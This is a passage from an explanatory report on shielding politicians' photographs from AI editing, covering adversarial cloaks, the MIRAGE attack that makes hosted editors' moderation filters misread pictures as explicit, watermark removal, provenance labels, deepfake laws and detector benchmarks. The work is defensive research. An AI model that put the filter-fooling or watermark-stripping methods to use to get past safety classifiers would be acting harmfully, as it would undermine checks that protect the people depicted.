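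The researchers tested the cloaks on VetoBench, the set of 300 edits they also used to measure how well the editors work on uncloaked pictures. It contains 100 harmless edits, 100 defamatory ones and 100 that depict graphic violence. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each edit had worked. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Editor and type of edit | No cloak | PhotoGuard | EditShield | DeContext | VETO |
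|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, within-scene | 78.67 | 18.00 | 6.00 | 20.67 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.2, new-scene | 83.33 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 42.00 | 6.00 |
| FIBO-Edit, within-scene | 67.33 | 35.33 | 10.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| FIBO-Edit, new-scene | 48.67 | 28.00 | 24.67 | 25.33 | 14.67 |

Each method ran at the strength that best balanced protection against visible damage, so the columns use different values of $\epsilon$. This matters most for new-scene edits on FLUX.2, where PhotoGuard appears to match VETO but needed an $\epsilon$ of 12, compared with 4 for VETO. With PhotoGuard also at 4, 38.67 per cent of those edits succeeded.

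On FIBO-Edit, VETO needed an $\epsilon$ of 12 and still let more edits through. Human raters also found VETO less effective there than the automatic judge did, counting 12.67 per cent of within-scene edits and 16.67 per cent of new-scene edits as successful. VETO protected less well against new-scene edits on both editors, possibly because these edits only have to keep the person, while within-scene edits must also keep the surroundings.

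The cloak on FLUX.2 held up in further tests. On 40 real photographs and pictures from another benchmark, it cut successful edits from 75 to 2.5 per cent. When the researchers tried each VetoBench edit five times, the share that worked at least once rose only from 3.3 to 7.3 per cent. The same cloak also worked against four other versions of FLUX.2, including a much smaller one.

VETO needs full access to the editor's parameters, so a photo's owner can use it against FLUX.2 but not against ChatGPT. A single cloak can cover two known editors, but its noise is more visible. Computing a cloak for FLUX.2 took about 70 seconds on a processor with far more memory than most home computers have.

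The results in the table also assume that the forger gets the file as the owner saved it. Social networks usually compress and resize pictures, and when the researchers simulated this, the faintest cloak ($\epsilon$ of 4) gave no protection. A version designed to survive such processing did better. Edits succeeded 55 per cent as often as on unprotected pictures at an $\epsilon$ of 8, and 16 per cent as often at an $\epsilon$ of 16. The stronger setting more than doubled the distortion. Politicians post much of their material on social networks, so these figures are a better guide for them than the 0.67 per cent in the table.

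### Making hosted services refuse a photograph

Cloaks computed on an open-weight model barely affect commercial editors. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of PhotoGuard on services from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and neither version stopped more than 13 per cent of edits on any service.

MIRAGE aims at the moderation filters instead. It alters a photograph so that the filter mistakes it for sexually explicit material, while people see an ordinary picture, and the service then refuses to edit it whatever the request says. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' filters, so they used eight openly available models as substitutes. Each substitute $F_i$ turns a picture or a phrase into a code. If $T$ is a small set of forbidden examples, the software maximises

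$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

under the usual limit on $\delta$. The cosine is higher when two codes are more alike. A change that misleads all eight substitutes has a good chance of misleading a ninth filter that nobody outside the company has seen.

In June 2026 the team tested 148 pictures cloaked with MIRAGE at an $\epsilon$ of 16. GPT-Image-2 refused all of them, Grok Imagine refused 94.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 88.5 per cent. Fainter cloaks did worse. At an $\epsilon$ of 4, GPT-Image-2 refused 50 per cent of 48 photographs of people, and the other two models refused about 20 per cent. MIRAGE therefore needs more visible changes than VETO does on FLUX.2. Computing one cloak took about 15 minutes.

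Nasery and colleagues tested two kinds of adversary. Against a weak one, which uses only ordinary picture adjustments, the services still refused more than 70 per cent of the photographs in every test. When a strong adversary also ran its own AI models, refusals fell to about 10 per cent or less in the worst tests, though some of the edits that got through no longer looked like the same person. MIRAGE alone offers little protection against someone who runs an open-weight editor without a filter. The team has begun to combine it with a PhotoGuard-style cloak but has so far shown only example pictures.

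The success rates may also have changed since June. Grok's refusals fluctuated within that month, and both OpenAI and Google have since released new image models. The researchers expect companies to tolerate some false alarms, because producing a harmful picture is worse for them than refusing a harmless one. But if many people cloaked their holiday photographs, customers would complain about the refusals, and a company could retrain its filter on cloaked pictures.

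### Which politicians a cloak can help

A cloak protects only the photograph it is applied to. Thousands of unshielded press photographs of any president or party leader are already online, and a forger needs only one, so shielding new pictures does almost nothing to protect these politicians. This conclusion follows from how cloaks work, but no one has tested them on politicians' photographs.

Even complete coverage would leave gaps. Suppose a candidate cloaks all ten of her portraits and each one has a 6 per cent chance of yielding a successful new-scene edit, as on FLUX.2. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

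$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$$

Within-scene edits are a partial exception, because they need a photograph of a particular event. If only one photographer covered the flood memorial and cloaked every picture before publishing it, a forger who wanted to add a grin to Marsh's face would have no easily edited photograph to start from. That is unlikely at a public event, where other press photographers and mourners with phones also take pictures, but it could happen at a small meeting.

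People often don't control the photographs they appear in. Nekima Levy Armstrong could not have shielded the photograph of her arrest, because the government took and published it. A cloak also doesn't stop anyone who has the original file from editing it.

Cloaking works much better for private people and candidates who are rarely photographed. A first-time school board candidate may put only one good portrait online, and she can cloak it before posting it on her campaign website. A forger could still photograph her at a meeting or find an old group picture, but that takes some effort, and few may bother for such an obscure target. The same applies to sexual fakes, because an ordinary woman who shares few pictures can shield most of them, which a member of Congress can't do.

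### Satire and news pictures

Neither VETO nor MIRAGE can distinguish satire from forgery. On FLUX.2, VETO cut the success rate of edits in VetoBench's harmless category from 91 to 6 per cent, and MIRAGE makes a service refuse every request to edit a protected photograph. A satirist who wants to put Marsh in a clown costume would fail along with a forger who wants to put her on a yacht. Her own press office would also be unable to edit the photograph unless it kept an uncloaked copy.

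Cloaking would do little to hinder satire of powerful politicians, and little to protect them, because plenty of uncloaked photographs of them are available. Satirists can also draw or use ordinary photo-editing software, which a cloak does not affect. Cloaking would hinder satire more when the target is a minor official whose only portrait is shielded, but that official also has the most to gain from the protection.

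When a news editor uses an AI tool to blur a bystander's face or remove dust from a scan, a cloak could spoil the picture or cause the service to reject it as pornography. A cloak also alters the photograph, however faintly, and some agencies may not accept that in a news picture. If agencies refuse to cloak what they publish, forgers will still have a steady supply of usable press photographs.

Erasure is a greater threat to free expression than shielding, because one developer's decision applies to everyone who uses the model. A teacher who asks for a picture of Merkel gets a stranger, with no explanation. A government could also press developers to erase its leader's face, which would stop people from making caricatures by typing the leader's name but would still let forgers upload a photograph. In their paper on GEM, Grebe and colleagues warn that such methods could suppress lawful expression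 or remove political content, and they call on developers to be open about which concepts they have erased.

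## Labels on edited images and the laws behind them

Erasure and cloaking aim to prevent an edit, while labelling allows the edit and tries to ensure that people can find out about it. Most labels start as a hidden mark that an image service adds to a picture and that a social network or reader can check later. This method suits pictures generated entirely by a model. It is harder to apply to a real photograph with one altered feature, because most of the marked picture is true.

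### SynthID, a watermark in the pixels

Google puts a watermark called SynthID in every image its models produce. According to Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The system consists of two neural networks. The encoder $f$ takes a finished picture $x$ and returns a copy with a faint pattern in its pixels. The decoder $g$ examines any picture and gives it a score, which should be high when the pattern is present. In simplified form, Google's engineers train the pair to solve

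$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where $+1$ means "marked" and $-1$ means "unmarked". The pattern has to survive $\tau$, a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The distance $d$ measures how different the marked copy looks, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps the pattern invisible. A stronger pattern would be easier to detect but also easier to see.

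The encoder receives only the finished picture, however the model produced it. If someone uses a Google editor to give Helen Marsh a grin at the flood memorial, the watermark presumably covers the mourners and the podium as well as her mouth. SynthID can also hold a short message, such as one identifying the model or customer that made the picture. In the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long, or about 17 letters of text, which leaves little room to describe an edit.

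Somebody also has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. Gowal and colleagues compare the score with those of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked and $n$ known to be marked:

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1 + \text{unmarked pictures that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

$$\rho_1 = \frac{1 + \text{marked pictures that score no higher}}{n+1}$$

A small $\rho_0$ means that unmarked pictures rarely score so high, and a small $\rho_1$ means that marked pictures rarely score so low. Suppose $n$ is 9,999 and the operator rules out an explanation, marked or unmarked, when its value is below 0.001. If only four unmarked pictures score at least as high, $\rho_0$ is 0.0005 and the operator can call the picture marked. If 299 unmarked pictures score at least as high and 199 marked ones score no higher, $\rho_0$ is 0.03 and $\rho_1$ is 0.02. Neither explanation is ruled out, so the system should decline to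 answer.

A threshold that looks strict can still produce many false alarms. If a social network checks 100 million unmarked photographs a day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it labels 100,000 genuine pictures a day as AI. A score near the threshold can also cross it when someone compresses the file again. That might explain why Google's detector returned two different results for the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, though Google has not said so.

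Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 images with 30 kinds of everyday change, including rotation, photo filters and added text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the decoder found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks when the changes varied randomly in strength and 99.72 per cent at the harshest settings. The best rival, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent. The developer ran these tests itself, and they measure resistance to accidental damage.

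An attacker can try to remove a watermark by having a second image model redraw the picture. Google hardened SynthID against weak versions of this attack, but Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a tool that attacks many kinds of watermark without access to the detector.

Precise editing could also let a forger cut Marsh's new mouth out of the marked picture and paste it into the original photograph, which leaves the watermark in only a tiny area. Gowal and colleagues leave such "fractional watermarks" for future work. Watermark Anything can mark separate areas of a picture, but Gowal and colleagues tested it only on whole images.

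### C2PA, a signed record in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a standard for provenance records. A record can include a picture's origin, its edits, and the source files used to make it. The program that writes the record also calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the image data. It then signs the hash and the other information with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate.

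A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the picture since, but not that the picture is true. For example, if someone photographs a good print of a fake, the camera will sign an accurate record that it took a photograph.

A C2PA record lists the edits made to a picture, which is its main advantage for edited images. It can show whether a model generated the whole picture or only parts of a photograph, and it can point back to the unedited source. Because the record is separate from the pixels, software often drops it by accident, and anyone can remove it on purpose. The standard therefore allows a watermark to link to a stored copy of the record, so that people can recover the picture's history even if the file has lost its own copy.

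### One photograph from camera to social network

Suppose a press photographer takes the picture of Marsh at the memorial with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera signs a record of the device and the time. When the photographer later crops and brightens the picture, the editing program adds both changes to the record and lists the camera file as the source.

A forger downloads the published picture, uploads it to a hosted editor and asks it to make the person grin. If the service follows the standard, it returns the edited picture with a watermark and a new entry in its record stating that AI altered a photograph. A reader who opened the record at this stage could trace the picture back to the press photograph and compare the two faces.

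The forger then posts a screenshot instead, which removes the record. The watermark is probably still there, but the social network will find it only if it runs the right company's decoder, and the result will show that AI was involved but not what changed. If the forger had used an open-weight editor with the marking code deleted, there would be nothing to find, and the best evidence would be the photographer's own signed file.

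| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Pixel watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Crop in a program that supports C2PA | Survives and lists the crop | Usually survives |
| Crop in a program that ignores C2PA | Lost or no longer valid | Usually survives |
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Redrawing by another image model | Lost | May be lost |
| Altered mouth pasted into the original photograph | Lost unless the program records the step | Probably too small to detect |

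The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and watermarks as easy to remove with a screenshot or compression software. Provenance records and some watermarks are that easy to remove, but the description does not fit the published test results for SynthID.

Even a label that survives is useless if nobody checks for it. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that many people ask chatbots whether a picture is real, but most chatbots do not look for the digital labels that California now requires.

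### A removed blemish and an added weapon

A simple label can misdescribe an edited photograph, as Meta found in 2024. That spring it began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard signals of AI use in the file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. One of them, the former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected that an editing program's cropping tool had triggered it. Meta acknowledged that light retouching could trigger the label, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation.

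The new wording did not imply that anyone had fabricated a picture, but it also gave readers less information. In September 2024 Meta went further and moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI had only edited, while keeping it visible on pictures that AI had generated. This was fair to photographers who had removed a blemish, but a picture of Marsh edited to add a grin, or a gun in her hand, could get a less prominent label than an AI-generated sunset.

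The label "AI was used" describes how a picture was edited, but readers want to know whether the picture is misleading. Few people would object to using AI to remove a blemish, but most would object to adding a weapon, even if a retoucher painted it by hand. As phones and editing programs build AI into ordinary retouching, more honest photographs will carry the label, so it will become a weaker sign that a picture is misleading.

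Google's check of the altered Talarico picture shows the same limit. Tuquero reported Gemini's finding that Google's AI had made or altered at least most of the picture. This may only describe how much of the picture carried the watermark, not how much was false, because an editor that marks the whole finished picture could produce the same result after a small change. In this case the femininity of the figure made the alteration obvious. If a picture showed Marsh looking slightly tired, readers could not tell from the same result whether the room, the event or only her eyelids were false.

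A light edit can also make a real photograph look fake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how someone can feed a genuine picture into an image generator, get it back unchanged except for a watermark, and then post authentic evidence with a mark that suggests it is fake.

Suppose a real photograph showed Marsh accepting an envelope of cash. A supporter could use an AI editor to improve the lighting slightly, then spread the watermarked copy. Marsh could then call the picture an AI fake and invite reporters to check the watermark. The test would correctly detect it, giving Marsh technical evidence to support a false denial. People who exploit the liar's dividend usually have no such evidence.

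A signed camera file would defeat the trick, because its record would predate the edit. An unmarked copy from before the edit would also help, if reporters could show that it came first. But witnesses who photograph wrongdoing often use ordinary phones and send the file through apps that remove its metadata. People who share such pictures may also innocently sharpen them with an AI tool and cause the same problem.

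### The European line between editing and fabrication

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. It also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use those systems, to visibly label deepfakes. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to find it.

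The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer. An opponent's campaign office that published the grinning Marsh would be a deployer and have to label the picture. A campaign outside the EU would have the same duty if it could foresee that Europeans would see its deepfake, for example because it posted the picture on the open internet. A private citizen who makes the fake for personal, non-professional reasons has no duty to label it. Neither does a social network that only passes it on, though the Commission encourages networks to preserve the marks.

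Providers do not have to mark "standard editing" or changes that leave the content and its meaning substantially as they were. Examples in the guidelines include small crops and colour corrections, removing dust and red-eye, and blurring faces. Edits that providers must mark include substantially changing a face, changing skin colour, and adding or removing objects or people where this changes the meaning.

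The Commission adjusted this line while drafting the guidelines. The law firm Covington reported that an earlier draft would have required a mark on black-and-white pictures that AI had colourised. The final version treats colourisation as standard editing. That is reasonable for a family album, but the model only estimates the colours, so a historian might want to know that AI added them.

A judge can apply a test based on meaning more easily than software can. For instance, the final list exempts the deletion of a background. Deleting the background from Marsh's portrait for a leaflet changes nothing important, but deleting the memorial from a picture in which she looks grave might make her seem bad-tempered. The provider's program performs the same operation both times and has no information about how the user will present the result.

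Marking everything is therefore the safest course for a provider. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. The guidelines contain no comparable penalty for marking a harmless edit. But if every service marked every edit, the marks would no longer show which edits the law requires providers to mark. The guidelines also don't require a full history of changes, so a reader may learn from a lawful mark only that AI generated or manipulated the content.

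Makers of evident satire must still disclose the use of AI, but a lighter rule lets them do so in a way that does not spoil the work. If a picture both informs and amuses, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The Commission's example of evident satire is a politician placed in a scene that clearly mocks a policy. A picture of Marsh on a yacht would qualify only if the joke was plain to its likely viewers, and a photorealistic one without a caption probably would not.

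These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after a revision of the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus. Cobalt, another law firm, says the revision came on 27 July and postponed other deadlines but kept this one. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but that extra time did not apply to the visible labels on deepfakes. Nobody has to label pictures made before August.

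Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from regulators. The code and the guidelines are recent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "substantially alter" means.

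### California's list of techniques

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it eight weeks later. The new law, SB 1000, applies to every publicly accessible image, video or audio generator in the state, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool for reading it, but no longer have to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

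The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels create a binary signal that may lead people to assume unlabelled pictures are authentic and labelled ones are suspect, when neither is necessarily true. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill with reservations, objected that visible labels are still the easiest for consumers to use. Both have a point, since a hidden disclosure can hold more detail, but most people scrolling past a picture will never look for it.

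The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires the disclosure to name the provider and the system, give the time and a unique identifier, and convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". The most natural reading is that the disclosure must distinguish created images from edited ones, which is more than European law requires. It does not have to describe the alteration.

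California exempts "minor modifications", which it defines by technique. The complete list is changes to brightness, contrast, colour or saturation, sharpening, resizing, scaling, cropping, file conversion and noise removal. Software can check edits against this list automatically, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether an edit changes the image's meaning. The table compares how the two sets of rules would probably apply to some common edits.

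| AI edit | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| Slight sharpening or cropping | No mark | No mark |
| Removing a small blemish | No mark | Mark |
| Blurring a bystander's face | No mark | Mark |
| Darkening a person's skin | Mark | Possibly no mark, as a change of brightness or colour |
| Adding a grin at a memorial | Mark | Mark |
| Adding a weapon | Mark | Mark |

The fourth row is the most troubling. The research on pictures of Barack Obama found that darker skin can bring negative stereotypes to mind, and the White House's version of the image of Levy Armstrong's arrest darkened her skin. If an editor changed only her complexion, a provider could argue that California's law required no disclosure. Cropping can mislead just as badly, for example by removing the mourners whose presence explains why Marsh looks grave.

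The academics who chaired one of the working groups on the European code called the European and Californian rules aligned, in a statement on the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* page. That fairly describes the basic duty to mark and detect, but the exemptions differ enough that a company serving both markets will find it simpler to mark any edit that either set of rules covers.

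Later stages of the Californian law reach beyond the makers of AI systems. TechInformed reports that large online platforms, and sites that host models for download, face further duties from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones from 2028. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it. This could fix the main weakness in the memorial example, where the record is lost before the image reaches the reader, but it would not help with the screenshot, which no longer has a record.

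### China's graded labels

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata and a visible one on content that could confuse or mislead the public. The visible-label requirement covers services that generate or swap faces, manipulate facial expressions or significantly change someone's identifying features. Marsh's grin would therefore need a visible label, even though she remains recognisable.

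Chinese platforms also have to check uploads for evidence of AI use and label them according to its strength. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares the use of AI, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. The three grades convey uncertainty about whether AI was used better than a single label would, but they don't show how much AI changed the content.

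The rules forbid people to remove, alter or forge labels, so running a true photograph through a generator to discredit it might count as an offence. But a provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep records for at least six months. These records make it easier to trace forgers, and also satirists in a country where the state controls political speech.

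### American bans on election deepfakes

Labelling laws let people publish a fake as long as they disclose it. More than twenty American states have gone further and restricted deceptive pictures of candidates around elections. Their definitions vary, so one state's law can cover a small edit to a photograph that another's does not.

| Law | Definition of the restricted material | A grin added to the memorial photograph |
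|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Seems authentic and gives a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the original | Probably covered |
| California, 2024 | Falsely appears to be an authentic record, and the changes are more than minor | Probably covered |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Realistically shows speech or conduct that did not happen, and depends largely on technical means | Covered if a grin counts as conduct |
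| Texas, 2019 | A video, made to deceive, of a real person doing something that did not happen | Not covered, because it is a still picture |

Both California laws use the phrase "materially deceptive". The 2019 test suits altered photographs well, because a court can compare the original with the copy and ask how the viewer's understanding changed. It is harder to apply to a wholly invented scene, which has no original. The 2024 version removed the need for an original and excluded minor changes that do not significantly alter the perceived content or meaning. Minnesota's definition easily covers invented scenes but could miss changes to someone's appearance, such as darker skin or older features, because these are neither speech nor conduct.

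All these laws have further conditions, such as an intent to deceive or to affect the result, and most apply only near an election, which in Texas means within 30 days. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage will already have happened by the time that period begins. The six advertisements in which Citizens for Sanity used AI to mock James Talarico appeared in June, about five months before the vote.

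### The rulings in California and Minnesota

California passed two of its election laws in 2024 after Elon Musk shared a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself a "diversity hire". AB 2839 restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some of it and label the rest. Christopher Kohls, who had made the video as a parody, sued, and other publishers and the company X filed their own challenges.

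In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839, comparing it to a hammer where a scalpel was needed. The law allowed parody only with a label, and the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down on First Amendment free-speech grounds. That month he also ruled against AB 2655, on the narrower ground that a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

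In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described both laws as blocked. It did not describe a third law from 2024 that way: AB 2355, which requires campaign committees to disclose when they use AI to alter an advertisement. A disclosure requirement is easier to defend in court than a ban because the speaker can still publish the picture, but a court can reject one too, as the ruling on the parody label shows.

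Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election, during set periods before party conventions and votes. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so was not at risk of prosecution, and that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. Neither finding settled whether the law is constitutional. X filed a separate lawsuit in April 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague for a platform to apply.

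The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because Mendez decided whether California's restrictions were lawful, while Provinzino decided whether these plaintiffs could have Minnesota's suspended early. Her reasoning may even leave satirists better protected in practice, since it means the law does not cover obvious parody. But it offers no such protection to someone whose joke is realistic and unlabelled.

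### Free speech and fair elections

Opponents of the bans argue that the government should not decide what is true in an election. American courts protect a good deal of false political speech, partly because officials could otherwise punish critics by calling their claims lies. A candidate who dislikes a caricature could use a ban to threaten its maker with legal costs in the last weeks of a campaign, and many people would delete the picture to avoid a legal fight. Opponents add that defamation law already covers the worst fakes and that a politician can reply in public.

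Supporters answer that a forged photograph is false evidence, which is hard to rebut with argument. If a fake appears two days before the vote, a defamation suit will end long after the winner has taken office. They often cite Slovakia, where a fake recording of a leading candidate discussing election fraud spread days before the 2023 election, which he lost. Nobody has shown that the recording caused his defeat, but the case shows how little time a candidate may have to respond.

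Precise editing strengthens the arguments both for and against banning misleading political images. A candidate's reply works best when she can produce the original or name witnesses, and she may have neither if the fake is a small change to an obscure photograph. But a law is most likely to catch innocent people when it covers small changes. Newspapers choose unflattering frames, campaigns darken their opponents' pictures, and cartoonists exaggerate tired eyes. Prosecutors would have to judge all of these under a ban broad enough to cover every misleading change of expression.

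The strongest case is therefore for a narrow ban. It would cover realistic pictures that falsely show a specific and serious act and are published knowingly and close to an election, with an exception for satire that does not dictate the size of the lettering. The ban would cover the envelope of cash if a forger had invented it, and perhaps the laughter at the memorial. It would not cover the slightly colder stare or the slightly darker face. Only disclosure rules could address those edits, and only if the disclosure described what had changed.

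## Detecting generated and altered political images

Disclosure laws only help when people who make pictures obey them. Checking an unlabelled picture requires detection, which means working out from the picture itself, or from other copies of it, whether someone generated or altered it. Some detectors read a particular company's watermark, while the others look for evidence left unintentionally.

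### What detectors look for

Frequency detectors measure patterns too fine for people to notice. When a generator expands its internal code into a full-size picture, it leaves faint regularities that a camera does not produce. To expose them, Lin and colleagues subtract from each picture $x_i$ a smoothed copy $D(x_i)$, which removes the visible scene and leaves only fine grain. They then use a Fourier transform to convert the grain into frequencies $F_i(k,l)$ and average the strength of each frequency over $I$ pictures:

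$$S(k,l) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} |F_i(k,l)|^2$$

A pattern that repeats across many pictures appears as a bright spot in $S$. For political fakes from social media, $S$ looked quite different than it did for the laboratory fakes that researchers usually train detectors on. The real pictures from social media also differed from real laboratory pictures, probably because social networks had compressed and shrunk the ones posted there.

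Other detectors start from a large network trained for a different task, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns to use those numbers to tell generated pictures from real ones. InterFaceGAN separated smiling faces from unsmiling ones in a similar way.

Reconstruction-error detectors run a picture $x$ through a diffusion model, which adds noise and removes it again to produce a reconstruction $R(x)$, and then measure the difference $|x - R(x)|$. A picture that a similar model generated should come back almost unchanged, while a real photograph loses details that the model cannot reproduce. The method works less well on a photograph of the invented politician Helen Marsh with an altered mouth, because nearly all of the picture is real. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini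 et al., 2025) lists a score no better than guessing for one such detector, DIRE, on a collection of partly altered pictures.

Localisation tools produce a map of the altered region of an image. Every camera sensor adds its own faint noise to a photograph, so if the noise around a politician's mouth differs from the noise in the rest of the picture, the map highlights the mouth. This is more useful to a fact-checker than the label "fake" alone, because it shows which part to investigate.

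Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions about a picture in words. They can notice visual errors, such as an extra finger, and use facts about the event shown. Some also search the web for reports about the same picture.

The simplest method is a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture rather than for traces of AI. If it finds the unaltered photograph, anyone can compare the two. The picture of Marsh on her yacht has no original, although a search might find the portrait used for her face.

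### The Purdue benchmark

In October 2025 Lin and colleagues published the first systematic test of detectors on political fakes that had actually circulated. They used 232 images and 173 videos from Purdue's database of political deepfakes, mostly from X and mostly about American politics. Ten hired annotators labelled every item by eye, without looking anything up. Specialists in political deepfakes then re-examined any item that fewer than eight annotators had called fake or that anyone had called real. "Fake" covered spliced photographs, memes and cartoons as well as AI images.

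The researchers tested 12 academic detectors, three from a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, nine commercial tools and ten vision-language models on the images. They used each one as released, as an ordinary user would.

Most detectors give a picture a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The AUC, or area under the curve, judges the scores without any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real picture, with ties counting half:

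$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{fake}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{fake}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and perfect ranking gives 100. The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes that a detector passes as real at a given threshold. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a detector might score two fakes at 0.9 and 0.4, and two real pictures at 0.3 and 0.1. Both fakes score higher than both real pictures, so the AUC is 100 per cent. But with a threshold of 0.5, the second fake passes as real, so the false acceptance rate is 50 per cent.

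The table gives a selection of the image results, in per cent.

| Detector | Type | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | Academic, frequency | 74.78 | 78.72 | 18.50 |
| F3Net | Academic, frequency | 71.54 | 89.36 | 2.89 |
| KitwareDetector | Government programme | 57.23 | 8.51 | 99.42 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 95.82 | 93.51 | 5.53 |
| Is It AI | Commercial | 96.15 | 89.61 | 12.00 |
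| Incode | Commercial, faces only | 52.70 | 91.07 | 2.56 |
| GPT-5 | Vision-language, paid | 96.63 | 84.55 | 18.00 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Vision-language, free | 56.34 | 86.21 | 0.00 |

SRM had the highest AUC of any academic detector, but the best commercial tools scored more than 20 points higher. Lin and colleagues suggest that commercial tools benefit from regular updates and more varied training data. The government detectors were built for older kinds of generator, and KitwareDetector classified nearly every fake as real.

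GPT-5 ranked the pictures better than any other system but missed 18 per cent of the fakes. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but a user who does not already know which pictures are fake has no way to choose the right threshold. Some of the misses may have been correct answers, because the prompt asked for the probability that a picture was AI-generated, while the labels also counted ordinary splices as fake.

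Accuracy is a poor guide here because the collection contains so few real pictures. The published scores fit 200 fakes and 32 real images, although the paper's description of the dataset gives 214 and 18. A program that labelled everything fake would score

$$\frac{200}{232} \approx 86.21\%$$

which is higher than GPT-5's accuracy. LLaVA-v1.5-13B did exactly that. Incode, which rejects pictures without a large enough face, reached 91.07 per cent even though its AUC was barely above chance.

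The academic detectors need a face to work on, so they were apparently scored on only 188 pictures, 173 of them fake. F3Net's percentages imply that it caught 168 of the fakes but wrongly flagged all 15 real pictures, while SRM's imply that it flagged eight of the 15. One reason may be that the researchers gave each picture the score of its most suspicious face, so a real photograph of a crowd had many chances to be flagged.

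Thirty-two real pictures are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely. GPT-5 apparently raised no false alarms, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of $f$ would raise none with probability $(1-f)^{32}$, which stays above 5 per cent until $f$ reaches about 0.09. GPT-5 could therefore wrongly flag about one real picture in eleven and still plausibly have produced this result. Reality Defender's scores imply about four false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 28 per cent. The real pictures were also unusual, since many were in the database because somebody had called them fake.

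Fake videos were harder to detect. The best academic detector had an AUC of 73.67 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85.28 per cent but missed 36.88 per cent of the fakes, and all three commercial video tools were less accurate than a program that labelled every video fake.

### When one picture in a hundred is fake

A social network scans mostly genuine pictures. If $\pi$ is the share of fakes in a feed, $r$ the share of fakes that a detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the probability that a flagged picture is really fake is

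$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

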